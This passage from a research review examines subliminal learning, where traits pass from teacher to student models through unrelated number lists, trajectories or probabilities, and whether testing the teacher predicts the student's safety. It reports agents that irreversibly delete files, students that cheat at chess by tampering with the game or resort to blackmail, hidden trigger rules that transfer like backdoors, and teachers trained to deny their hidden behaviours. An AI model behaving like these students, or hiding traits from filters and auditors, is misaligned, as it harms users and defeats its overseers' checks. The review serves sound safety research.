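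The steering account leaves some things unexplained. Adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model does not reproduce the whole preference. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's vector predicted transfer well, but no better than asking the teacher about its preference. The groups also disagree about the optimizer. Blank and colleagues found that the effect requires an adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Three other groups obtained it with plain gradient descent, though Morgulis and Hewitt needed learning rates at least a thousand times higher than with Adam for three of their four models. Blank and colleagues tried one of the other groups' settings and could not reproduce the result.

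The explanations based on divergence tokens and steering vectors are compatible. Divergence tokens mark where the data differ from what an ordinary model would generate, and a steering vector describes the change in the student that best accounts for that difference.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA partly because the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, where students named cats in 39.0% of answers, and fell to 1.2% at rank 256. The preference for wolves peaked at rank 32, with 50.4%.

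Five groups have trained all of a model's weights in experiments that bear on this claim. One of these groups, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026), trained a model that reads images as well as text.

| Study | How the teacher got its trait | Result of training all the student's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer |
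| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer in three models |
| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | Transfer, weaker than with LoRA |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Transfer in a small Pythia model |
| Amjith and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer in two students |

The failures occurred with prompted teachers, which seem to leave a weaker signal than steered ones. The learning rate may also have contributed. Nief and colleagues list only 0.0002, and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate; Morgulis and Hewitt used 0.00002. Lawrence Feng's (2026) LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* showed that the amount of data also matters. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per teacher, while Amjith and colleagues collected 100,000. So the effect does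 not require LoRA, but LoRA often makes it much stronger for the same amount of data.

Different animals transfer best at different ranks, possibly because restricting training can strengthen a trait or block it, depending on whether the directions that remain include the trait. In the two-weight model, if only w₁ can change, the student has to raise it to 0.1 to match the teacher's number, and it acquires the whole owl score. If both weights can change, the student matches the number with only a fifth of the owl score. If only w₂ can change, it acquires none. Nobody has shown that this explains the differences between animals.

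A developer who trains all the weights on a modest dataset probably faces less risk from this effect than the LoRA experiments suggest. Pretraining and large post-training runs use far more data, so the trait's failure to transfer at 10,000 examples is weak evidence that it won't transfer in those runs.

### Related traits

A student can acquire a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not identical. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a favorite color, animal or city and had them write unrelated material, including two-digit numbers, chemical symbols, solutions to math problems and Python code. They measured how much training on this material raised the student's log-probability for each of 30 possible favorites. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. In 508 of those 678, an answer from the same group, such as another shade of the same color, gained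 more than the favorite. For example, training on data from a teacher whose favorite was emerald raised "green" more than "emerald".

The clearest case is a teacher model with a strong preference for vermilion. Compared with a control student, its student became roughly 54,000 times as likely to answer "red" (from a very low base), 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet", and only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". A developer who knew about the teacher's preference and tested the student only for vermilion would find almost nothing. The result also depended on when training stopped. At step 50, the red shades had all gained about equally, and "red" and "scarlet" rose above the others only later.

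These are ratios, so an answer with a large one can still be rare, but Zhao and Zhong report that related answers also often end up more probable than the teacher's favorite. All of the traits were simple preferences. A more important open question is whether a teacher with one kind of misconduct would produce a student with a related kind.

The student can even acquire the opposite of the teacher's attitude. Amjith and colleagues instructed some teachers to love cats and others to hate them, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. A test of the cat-hating teachers would have correctly found no love of cats, yet their data made students love cats, which is a counterexample to the second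 inference.

It does not happen with every trait. Students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favorite color only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of teachers that loved it. The hatred also affected the students' weights. Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly each student's weight changes pointed toward them. For all 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the top word was "disgusting".

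### Transfer from text to images

Traits can also cross from text to images. Amjith and colleagues trained student copies of Qwen3-VL-8B only on number lists, then showed them unrelated pictures, such as clouds and landscapes. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of these pictures had moved toward those of pictures showing the teacher's favorite thing.

The same model processes prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, so the researchers could replace it with a student without changing the rest of the generator. Cat students raised the share of pictures showing a cat by 8.9 percentage points on the prompt "My favorite cute creature." In a separate comparison, fully fine-tuned students raised it by 21.4 points and LoRA students by 9.9 on the prompt "My favorite animal."

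Students of teachers with a favorite color shifted their representations of pictures about as far as the animal students did, but the color became barely more common in the pictures they generated. Adding the shift to every word of a prompt can change which animal appears, but the color of a dress depends mostly on the word "dress". A tester who looked only at the pictures would therefore clear a student that prefers crimson, even though it reveals that preference when asked in text.

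### Safety for a particular student and recipe

Whether a student learns a trait from generated data can depend on the student's base model, so the data does not carry the trait the way a document carries its statements. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on the same number lists, written by a 7B teacher with a preference for cats. The 7B student named cats in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0% before training. In the other four sizes, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a letter-counting skill did not transfer to a student with a different base model, although that model could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

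Choosing a teacher with a different base model is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that traits won't transfer. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's next-token probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the preference transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher built on the student's own base model.

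Much of this transfer seems to be fairly ordinary teaching, since a teacher model that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability and the student can copy that. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the researchers removed animal names from the loss. Transfer from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one then almost disappeared, but some remained between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

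A model's ability to pass on a preference can differ from its ability to acquire one. In the on-policy experiments, the 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. At step 2,000, early in pretraining, a model could already pass a preference to later versions of itself but could acquire almost nothing from them. A dataset that has no effect on one student may therefore still affect another, including a later checkpoint of the same model.

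The system prompt used in training can also act as an unintended trigger for the trait. Nief and colleagues trained their cat students under Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 8, those students named cats in 39.0% of answers under the same prompt, 2.6% with no system prompt, and 1.0% under a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. Some students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's.

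The strength of a trait in the teacher also does not determine how much of it the data will transfer. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers to prefer bears using synthetic documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on much less of the bias. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. Two teachers with the same score on a test of the right trait can therefore differ in how much of it they pass on.

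A claim that a dataset is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the student's base model and checkpoint, which weights will be trained, the learning rate, the length of training and the system prompt. A company that generates data for its own next model can specify all of these, but someone who publishes a dataset for anyone to download cannot. Some users of a public dataset may well start from the same base model as the teacher.

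## Experiments in which the teacher's fault is visible to a test

Some teachers have faults that a suitable test would find. A developer who runs that test still needs to know whether the teacher's score predicts the student's, or at least sets an upper limit on it. Several groups have measured both models, and their results provide some evidence on this.

The original subliminal learning paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), included one such teacher, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code. Such fine-tuning makes a model misbehave far outside programming. The teacher wrote number lists, from which the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time. Students trained on the teacher's correct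 solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The experiment had only one level of teacher misalignment, so it can't show how a student's misalignment changes as its teacher's gets worse.

### Weakening a teacher by degrees

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to make teachers that refused harmful requests less and less often. For each model, they averaged the activations on 148 harmful prompts and on 165 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a steering vector for refusal. Subtracting more of this vector while the model writes makes it refuse less.

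The steered and unsteered versions of each model answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers kept only the prompts to which neither version gave a repetitive or broken answer. They then used LoRA to train one student on each set of answers, starting from the original chat model. They gave every teacher and student 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The attack success rate is the percentage of responses it judged unsafe.

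| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Konig and colleagues summarize each pair of models by a transfer ratio, the share of the teacher's deterioration that reaches the student:

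τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate)

The ratio τ is 0 when there is no transfer and 1 when transfer is complete. For the most strongly steered Llama teacher, τ = (33 − 2) / (97 − 1) = 0.32. For the corresponding Qwen teacher, τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

The ratio varies even within one model, so a developer can't measure it once and then predict any student from its teacher's score. Applying Llama's 0.32 to the teacher that failed 45% of the time predicts a student rate of 16%, but the actual rate was 5%. In Qwen, the ratio for the 23% teacher is also 0.32, which predicts 34% for the student of the 92% teacher, but the actual rate was 60%.

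Konig and colleagues interpret the Llama results as a threshold, with the student's own safety training resisting the signal in the data until the teacher is badly compromised. They suggest that Qwen's safety training resists less. The jump is clear, since the 95% confidence interval for the 25% student runs from 17.5% to 34.3%, well above the control's 0.6% to 7.0%. The evidence that nothing transfers below the threshold is weaker, because 5 unsafe responses in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

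The study also does not establish what in the answers the students learned from. The prompts were harmless, but nobody screened the answers for tone, so a visible change such as fewer warnings may explain part of the effect. Konig and colleagues also did not steer the teacher in a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher weakens its students' refusals. At the highest steering strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate text, so the ratio of 0.25 at the next-highest strength is more reliable than the 0.32 at the highest.

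### Agents that delete things

A refusal test would miss a fault that appears only when a model acts. In Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, the teacher is an agent with a deletion bias, a tendency to perform destructive file operations through a tool interface. The researchers collected the teacher's trajectories (records of its successive actions) on safe tasks only, filtered out explicit deletion keywords, and trained students on the rest.

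The researchers tested the students on ambiguous tasks, where an agent could choose a destructive action or a harmless one. The students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% at baseline. To measure actual damage, the researchers also let the students work over several turns in an environment that carried out their commands. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% at baseline. They acquired the bias even though the keyword filter had kept explicit deletions out of the data.

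The effect was much smaller on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The teacher showed the bias 51.2% of the time, the student 7.7%, and the baseline model never did. If the original teacher's rate was also about zero, the transfer ratio was roughly 0.15.

To learn how this teacher treats files, a developer would have to give it files and an unclear instruction. A teacher that deletes files half the time would fail this test quickly. Testing it with harmful requests, as in JailbreakBench, would reveal little about how it treats files.

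### What the controls remove

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's caution even when the data are harmless, so a rise over the baseline need not come from the teacher's fault. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control student on trajectories from a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks. In a small test with 20 ambiguous tasks, the control's deletion rate rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 80 to 95 points for students of biased teachers. Fine-tuning alone could therefore account for up to a quarter of the increase in those students.

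Even with a random-task control, a student may delete more because the biased teacher's data differs in form from the control's data. For example, if the biased teacher's trajectories always begin with a tool call, a student trained on them may learn to act immediately instead of asking what the user meant. It would then delete more on ambiguous tasks without having any preference for deletion.

A format-matched control, which Dang and colleagues also used, removes this effect. The control's training data have the same form as the biased teacher's but were generated without the bias. Both students learn the format, so the difference between them comes from the bias. Konig and colleagues' design includes such a control, because the steered and unsteered teachers answer identical prompts. Training itself did little harm in that study, where the control students had attack success rates of 2%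 and 6%, compared with 1% and 4% for the unsteered teachers.

Many claims that a student is unsafe are based only on comparing it with the same model before training. This comparison can show that a dataset and recipe made the model worse, which may be all a developer needs to know before releasing it, but it can't show that the teacher was the cause. It therefore provides no evidence about whether testing the teacher would have helped.

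### How much the training seed matters

The 35.5% figure for the deletion bias is the average of three training runs with different random seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the examples. The three students chose a destructive action first on 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of the tasks.

Dang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials across three students. If these were split evenly, each student had 500, enough to measure its rate to within about 4 percentage points. But the standard deviation between students is about 26 points, and more trials on the same three would not reduce it. All three were well above the 1.2% baseline, so the bias transferred. The average amount of transfer with this recipe remains very uncertain, and a developer who had trained only one student could have seen a modest problem or a severe one.

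This also weakens the evidence for a threshold in Llama-2. Konig and colleagues trained one student at each steering strength, so part of the jump from 5% to 25% could be due to a difference between seeds. The steady rise across the Qwen students is harder to explain this way, because differences between seeds would have to put four results in increasing order by chance.

The choice of seed sometimes matters less. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of a harm-avoiding teacher with students of a harm-accepting one. Both teachers were made from Qwen3-32B. The harm-avoiding teacher's students were more cautious in every run, so a developer would have drawn the same conclusion from any of the seeds. Over three seeds, the gap was 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B students, and 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 points for students made from Granite-4.1-8B, a model from a different family.

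The choice of student can matter as much as the seed. In a second set of experiments, Dang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for chmod, a command that changes file permissions, over other commands that could do the same job. This preference is harmless in itself and easy to count. Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters used chmod first 100% of the time. Their 8-billion-parameter students used it first 30% of the time, and their 3-billion-parameter students did so 55% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter student stayed at its original 5% when trained by a 3-billion-parameter teacher that used chmod first 85% of the time.

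These tests used only 20 tasks, so each task accounts for 5 percentage points. The larger differences are still hard to attribute to chance. A Qwen student went from 0% to 45% after training on data from a Llama teacher, although Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through number lists generally required a shared or closely matched base model. Dang and colleagues did not identify what in the trajectories carried the preference. It may be an ordinary pattern of behavior that any model can learn, which would explain why the preference transferred between model families.

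### Teachers that are bad at one kind of task

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced the largest set of paired scores. They used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example starts to misbehave in unrelated contexts. They divided prompts by domain (medicine, finance or sports) and by task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing), which gave twelve cells, such as medical advice or sports summarization. Each teacher trained on 4,100 harmful examples from one cell.

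The students started from the original, well-behaved model and trained on harmless prompts covering 29 topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the teachers' responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 60 on both. They tested teachers and students on all twelve cells, counting a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

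They compared SFT on the teacher's text, training on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for the same text, and on-policy distillation. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned responses.

| Model | Teacher | SFT student | Student trained on probabilities | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |
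| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

SFT students were misaligned 54% to 57% as often as their teachers, and the other students 77% to 80% as often. Among the Llama and OLMo teachers, those trained on bad tutoring were the most misaligned, followed by advice, critique and summarization. Their students ranked in the same order under every form of distillation.

This is the best evidence that a teacher's score can predict a student's. The relationship holds for averages over three teachers and twelve test cells, with the prompts, recipe and model family fixed. The researchers tried six learning rates and reported the best run for each method, so a developer who picked a rate without a search might see less transfer.

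Filtering made little difference to misalignment in on-policy distillation. The researchers removed misaligned student responses before each training update, which discarded 15% to 20% of them. After three epochs (passes through the prompts), 39.6% of the Llama students' responses were misaligned with the filter and 39.3% without it. The students therefore learned the misalignment from the teacher's scores on responses that passed the filter.

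### What the teacher decides and what the data decide

The prediction does not hold when the training prompts change. Askin and colleagues distilled Llama teachers that were misaligned in 83.3% of their responses on four of the cells, compared with 6.7% for the original model. They used either the broad set of harmless prompts or MATH, a collection of competition problems. SFT students reached 57.6% with the broad prompts but only 25.6% with MATH, even though the MATH set contained 7,500 responses and the broad set 1,200. The transfer ratio, which is the student's increase over the original model's rate divided by the teacher's increase, was about 0.66 for the broad prompts and 0.25 for MATH.

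Teachers with the same score produced very different students. Askin and colleagues suggest that a teacher has fewer opportunities to differ from an ordinary model when it writes mathematical solutions, which fits the account based on divergence tokens. Generating only mathematics from a flawed teacher is less risky than generating open-ended conversation, but it still carries some risk.

In SFT, the model that writes the text is also the one the student imitates. When the student trains on probabilities instead, one model can write the responses while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this to test which of the two models determines on which prompts the student misbehaves. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B on bad medical tutoring and another on bad sports summaries, then tried all four combinations of response writer and probability source. The columns on the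 right give the student's rate of misaligned responses on three kinds of prompt.

| Model supplying probabilities | Model writing the text | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 76.0% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 20.8% | 19.5% |
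| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

The whole pattern changes when a different model supplies the probabilities, but changing the writer has little effect. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data control how much of it reaches the student. This is roughly what the derivation for a single training step would suggest, since the text affects how strongly each weight responds, but the difference the student is learning to remove comes from the teacher.

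They also replaced the teacher's responses with MATH's reference solutions, which no faulty model had written. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's probabilities for these solutions gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. Inspecting the reference solutions could not have revealed the problem, so a developer using this method needs to test the model that supplies the probabilities, even if that model didn't write the text.

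The same mechanism can repair a student. Askin and colleagues took Llama students that were misaligned in 75.3% of their responses and trained them on a well-behaved teacher's probabilities. With the harmless prompts, the rate fell to 0.4%. It fell to 3.3% even when the text consisted of 800 of the harmful examples that had caused the misalignment. A well-behaved teacher gives harmful continuations a low probability, and the student learns to do the same.

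Good teachers restored alignment almost completely, but bad teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues think this may be because the models had extensive safety training before the experiment, which would make it easier to return to good behavior than to leave it. If so, the asymmetry might not appear in a student without such training.

The result with harmful text does not carry over to SFT. An SFT student learns to reproduce whatever the text contains, and SFT on those same harmful examples had made the students misaligned. A developer who has only sampled text therefore cannot rely on a good teacher to compensate for bad examples from another source. The separation between what the teacher determines and what the data determine has not been tested in that setting.

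### Testing the wrong task

A teacher's fault can be obvious on one task and nearly invisible on another. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread easily across domains but less easily across tasks, in both teachers and students. The domain of the teacher's harmful examples made little difference on average. Qwen students trained by SFT were misaligned in 27.0% of their responses when those examples came from medicine, 27.6% when they came from sports and 26.8% when they came from finance.

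The rate of misaligned responses depended heavily on the task. One Qwen student, trained on the probabilities of a teacher that gave bad medical advice, was misaligned in 87.5% of its responses to requests for medical advice, 44.2% on medical tutoring, and 4.5% on sports summaries. A developer who tested this student only on sports summaries and accepted any misalignment rate below 5% would have passed it.

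One Llama student had a teacher that had learned to write bad medical summaries, and 30.8% of the student's medical summaries were misaligned. Its rate on financial critiques was 6.5%, about the same as the original Llama's average of 6.7% on medical and sports advice and critiques, so a test made of financial critiques would not have revealed the fault.

Test designers often vary the topic of their prompts but keep the type of request the same. Askin and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations of emergent misalignment did this. They compared medicine with finance, for example, but always asked for advice. Based on Askin and colleagues' results, a test that asks for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries on one topic would be more informative than one that asks for advice on four topics.

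Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves a lot, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves very little. A language model rated prompts for this property without seeing any responses, and the prompts it rated higher produced more misalignment. A low misalignment score on summaries may therefore mean only that the model had few opportunities to do harm.

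### Whether the teacher's score is a ceiling

In these experiments, the students of faulty teachers mostly scored better than their teachers. Every student of a strongly steered teacher was safer than its teacher, and Askin and colleagues' students were safer than their teachers on average. If this were always true, a developer could treat the teacher's failure rate as a worst case for the student.

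Some experiments are exceptions. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, a lower rate than any of the three students had before training. The researchers trained the students on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 other harmful prompts, expecting the students to become safer.

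The students' rate of unsafe responses rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama change was not statistically significant. The Gemma result was stable across seeds, with an average of 19.7% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

The answers seem to be part of the cause. A language model classified 33.1% of them as "boundary" examples, meaning careful, detailed responses that were safe but close to harmful subjects. Removing these reduced the damage and reversed it in some students. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training, and that distillation amplified the teacher's remaining weaknesses. They had no control students trained on similar answers from a different teacher, so they cannot separate these causes.

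A student can therefore fail often even if its teacher rarely does. The student may be less safe than the teacher before training starts, or may become less safe while learning something else. A student can also show a behavior it learned from its teacher more often than the teacher does. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes students that resort to blackmail more often than their teachers.

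A failed test is more useful to a developer than a passed one. Teachers as bad as the ones in these studies would fail a test of the relevant behavior on the relevant task within a few dozen prompts, and rejecting them would have prevented most of the harm that the studies attribute to the teacher. A developer who wanted to use such a teacher anyway, perhaps because it was very good at mathematics, could not calculate a safe level of failure from the published ratios, because they range from about zero to 0.61 in the stronger conditions of Konig and colleagues alone.

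The experiments are least informative about teachers that nearly pass. At the weakest steering strength, the Qwen teacher and its student each gave one more unsafe response in 100 than their controls, so the transfer ratio was 1.00. One more or one fewer unsafe response from the student would have made it 2 or 0.

Measuring transfer from such teachers would take far larger tests. Suppose a teacher's failure rate is one percentage point higher than it should be and the transfer ratio is 0.3, so that the student's failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need to give about 37,000 prompts to the student and the same number to its control. They would also need to repeat the training with many seeds to distinguish such a small difference from the ordinary variation between runs.

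## Experiments in which the teacher's trait is hidden or changes form

A teacher whose fault appears only on rare prompts can pass a test of any practical size. If the prompts used to generate data also exclude such cases, the fault will not appear in the data either. The value of a clean test then depends on whether students trained on that data still acquire the fault.

### A trigger that never appears in the data

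Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the teacher that answers in French only when a prompt contains a female name. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to follow the rule. The copies answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others.

Each teacher then continued lists of numbers. The researchers kept about 90,000 lists per teacher, the half that differed most from what the original model would write, and trained a student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. They used only the probabilities of tokens that can occur in a list of numbers, so the training data contained no names or French.

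After training, the three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% individually) and on 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teachers had never seen in training. The students had therefore acquired both the behavior and its condition, so a test that missed the fault in the teacher would also miss it in the student.

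Sampled text carried the rule much less efficiently. For this version, the researchers made the teacher with a steering vector and generated 4.5 million number lists. The student first answered a female name in French only after about 3.4 million training examples. The rate of such answers peaked at 17.0% and had dropped to 8.5% by the last checkpoint. The researchers trained only one student this way, so the number of examples needed could be quite different in another run.

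The main result also depended on limiting LoRA to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in both teacher and student. When the researchers applied LoRA of the same rank to all layers, the students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time. Developers don't normally limit LoRA to the attention layers, and they have no reason to keep only the lists most typical of the teacher. The experiment shows that a hidden rule can pass through unrelated data, but 23.5% is probably a poor guide to how much would pass in an ordinary pipeline.

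### Skills and cheating at chess

A trait can also go undetected because nobody thinks to test for it. Dubiński and colleagues tried three traits without triggers that a typical set of safety questions would not cover.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an arbitrary function (R²) | Probabilities, on word lists and chat answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a linear formula |
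| Counting letters | Sampled chat answers | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |
| Cheating at chess | Probabilities, on number lists | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

The function came from a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. It could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that a model's answers account for. The student's score of 0.38 is higher than that of the best linear formula, so the student had learned some of the function's nonlinear structure. But with two other random networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas.

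The student that scored 0.38 also learned something that a steering vector did not reproduce. The researchers trained a vector directly on the task, and it matched the student on ordinary inputs. But on inputs halfway between whole numbers, the vector's R² fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. If subliminal learning always amounted to copying one vector, the student should not have generalized better than the best vector the researchers could find.

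Unlike the function, letter counting transferred through sampled text, and it took only 11,000 answers to everyday requests. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 26.6%. Letter counting probably differed from the French rule because the original model could already count letters, though badly, so training only had to strengthen an existing ability. This is worrying for safety because a pretrained model was trained on a great deal of dishonest and reckless writing and can already imitate it, so bad traits may be more like letter counting than like a random function.

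In the chess experiment, the model plays as an agent against a chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game. The researchers steered a teacher until it cheated in nearly every game, then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists cheated in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. One game of chess would have exposed this teacher, but a safety suite of single questions and answers would not have included a game.

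### Conditional rules that did not transfer

Other attempts to pass on a conditional rule have failed. Dang and colleagues trained three teachers to act destructively only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. These teachers chose a destructive action first on 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of tasks with the phrase, and on 6.0%, 11.6% and 7.4% without it. Their students showed no effect (−0.6, +0.2 and −1.0 percentage points), whereas the group's unconditional deletion teachers passed on a strong bias.

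Dang and colleagues note that these teachers had learned the behavior less thoroughly than the unconditional ones, which may explain the result. Three students are also too few to rule out frequent transfer. By the calculation used for clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the share of training runs that transfer the rule is 63%.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a conditional rule with a broader trait in the same models. They fine-tuned some teachers on questions from a science benchmark, either GPQA or ARC-Challenge, and taught others to refuse any request containing a trigger. Every teacher wrote number lists and answers to general questions. Each student trained on 3,000 examples of one kind or the other, using either the sampled text or the teacher's probabilities.

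The benchmark knowledge passed through sampled text, though the evidence is stronger for ARC-Challenge than for GPQA. Number lists from GPQA-trained teachers raised the average GPQA score of four students from 26.3% to 29.4%. Only one of these students had a control. Its score rose 3.5 points after training on lists from the GPQA-trained teacher and 2.0 points after training on lists from a teacher with no GPQA training, a difference of three questions on the 198-question test. The same student scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge after training on lists from an ARC-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on control lists. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so random variation in which questions were chosen cannot easily explain the gap.

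The refusal rule did not pass through sampled text. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests containing the trigger. Averaged over four triggers and both kinds of data, students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of such requests, compared with 2.2% for the original models. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%, although none of the training examples demonstrated the rule. Distilling from probabilities therefore carries a larger risk of passing on a hidden rule than training on text.

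These null results come from small datasets. The French rule needed about a thousand times as many examples before it appeared in a student trained on text. Mansurov and colleagues also trained all the weights, which weakened transfer from small datasets in earlier experiments with animal preferences. They ran most conditions with one seed. Their experiment is good evidence that a conditional rule is harder to pass on than benchmark knowledge, but only weak evidence that such a rule cannot be passed on.

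### Why a rare rule leaves a faint signal

Mansurov and colleagues propose that a conditional rule barely changes a teacher's outputs when its trigger is absent, so ordinary text gives the student little to learn from. But benchmark training seems to shift the teacher's probabilities slightly at many positions.

This agrees with the derivation for a single training step, in which the student does not change if the teacher's outputs on the training prompts match the original model's. The conclusion also holds for longer training. If a teacher assigns exactly the same probabilities as a clean model on every generation prompt, the two models produce statistically identical datasets, so no student could learn the difference.

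Fine-tuning a model to follow a rule in one situation usually affects its behavior in others. Teaching a model to answer Claire in French changes weights that the model also uses to continue a list of numbers, so the probabilities of some digits shift slightly. An evaluator who reads the model's answers would not notice this shift.

A student can learn from these small shifts, but the amount of data it needs depends heavily on whether it trains on the teacher's probabilities or on sampled text. Suppose that at some kind of position, a clean model writes the digit 7 in 10% of cases and the teacher does so in 10.1%. The teacher's probabilities show the difference immediately. Sampled text shows it only through the frequency of 7s, whose standard error after n such positions is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n). The difference reaches two standard errors after about 360,000 positions. If the teacher's rate were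 11%, 3,600 positions would be enough. A shift one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as much data, which may be why the French rule needed millions of lists.

A trait can therefore be hidden from a test and still have a strong effect on the data. An evaluation measures how the teacher answers the test prompts, while transfer depends on how the trait changes the teacher's probabilities on the generation prompts. A narrow trigger has little effect on either, so the rule that is hardest to detect is also hard to pass on. The chess cheat might not show up in ordinary safety questions, yet the number lists held enough information to change the student a great deal.

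### Teachers trained to keep a secret

A trait can also be hidden because the model denies having it. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) distilled models from AuditBench. Automated auditors using plain chat had found the hidden behavior in that collection in only about a third of runs. For each of the 14 behaviors, they had one model answer everyday requests, then trained the original Llama 3.3 70B on the probabilities that model gave its 20 most likely tokens.

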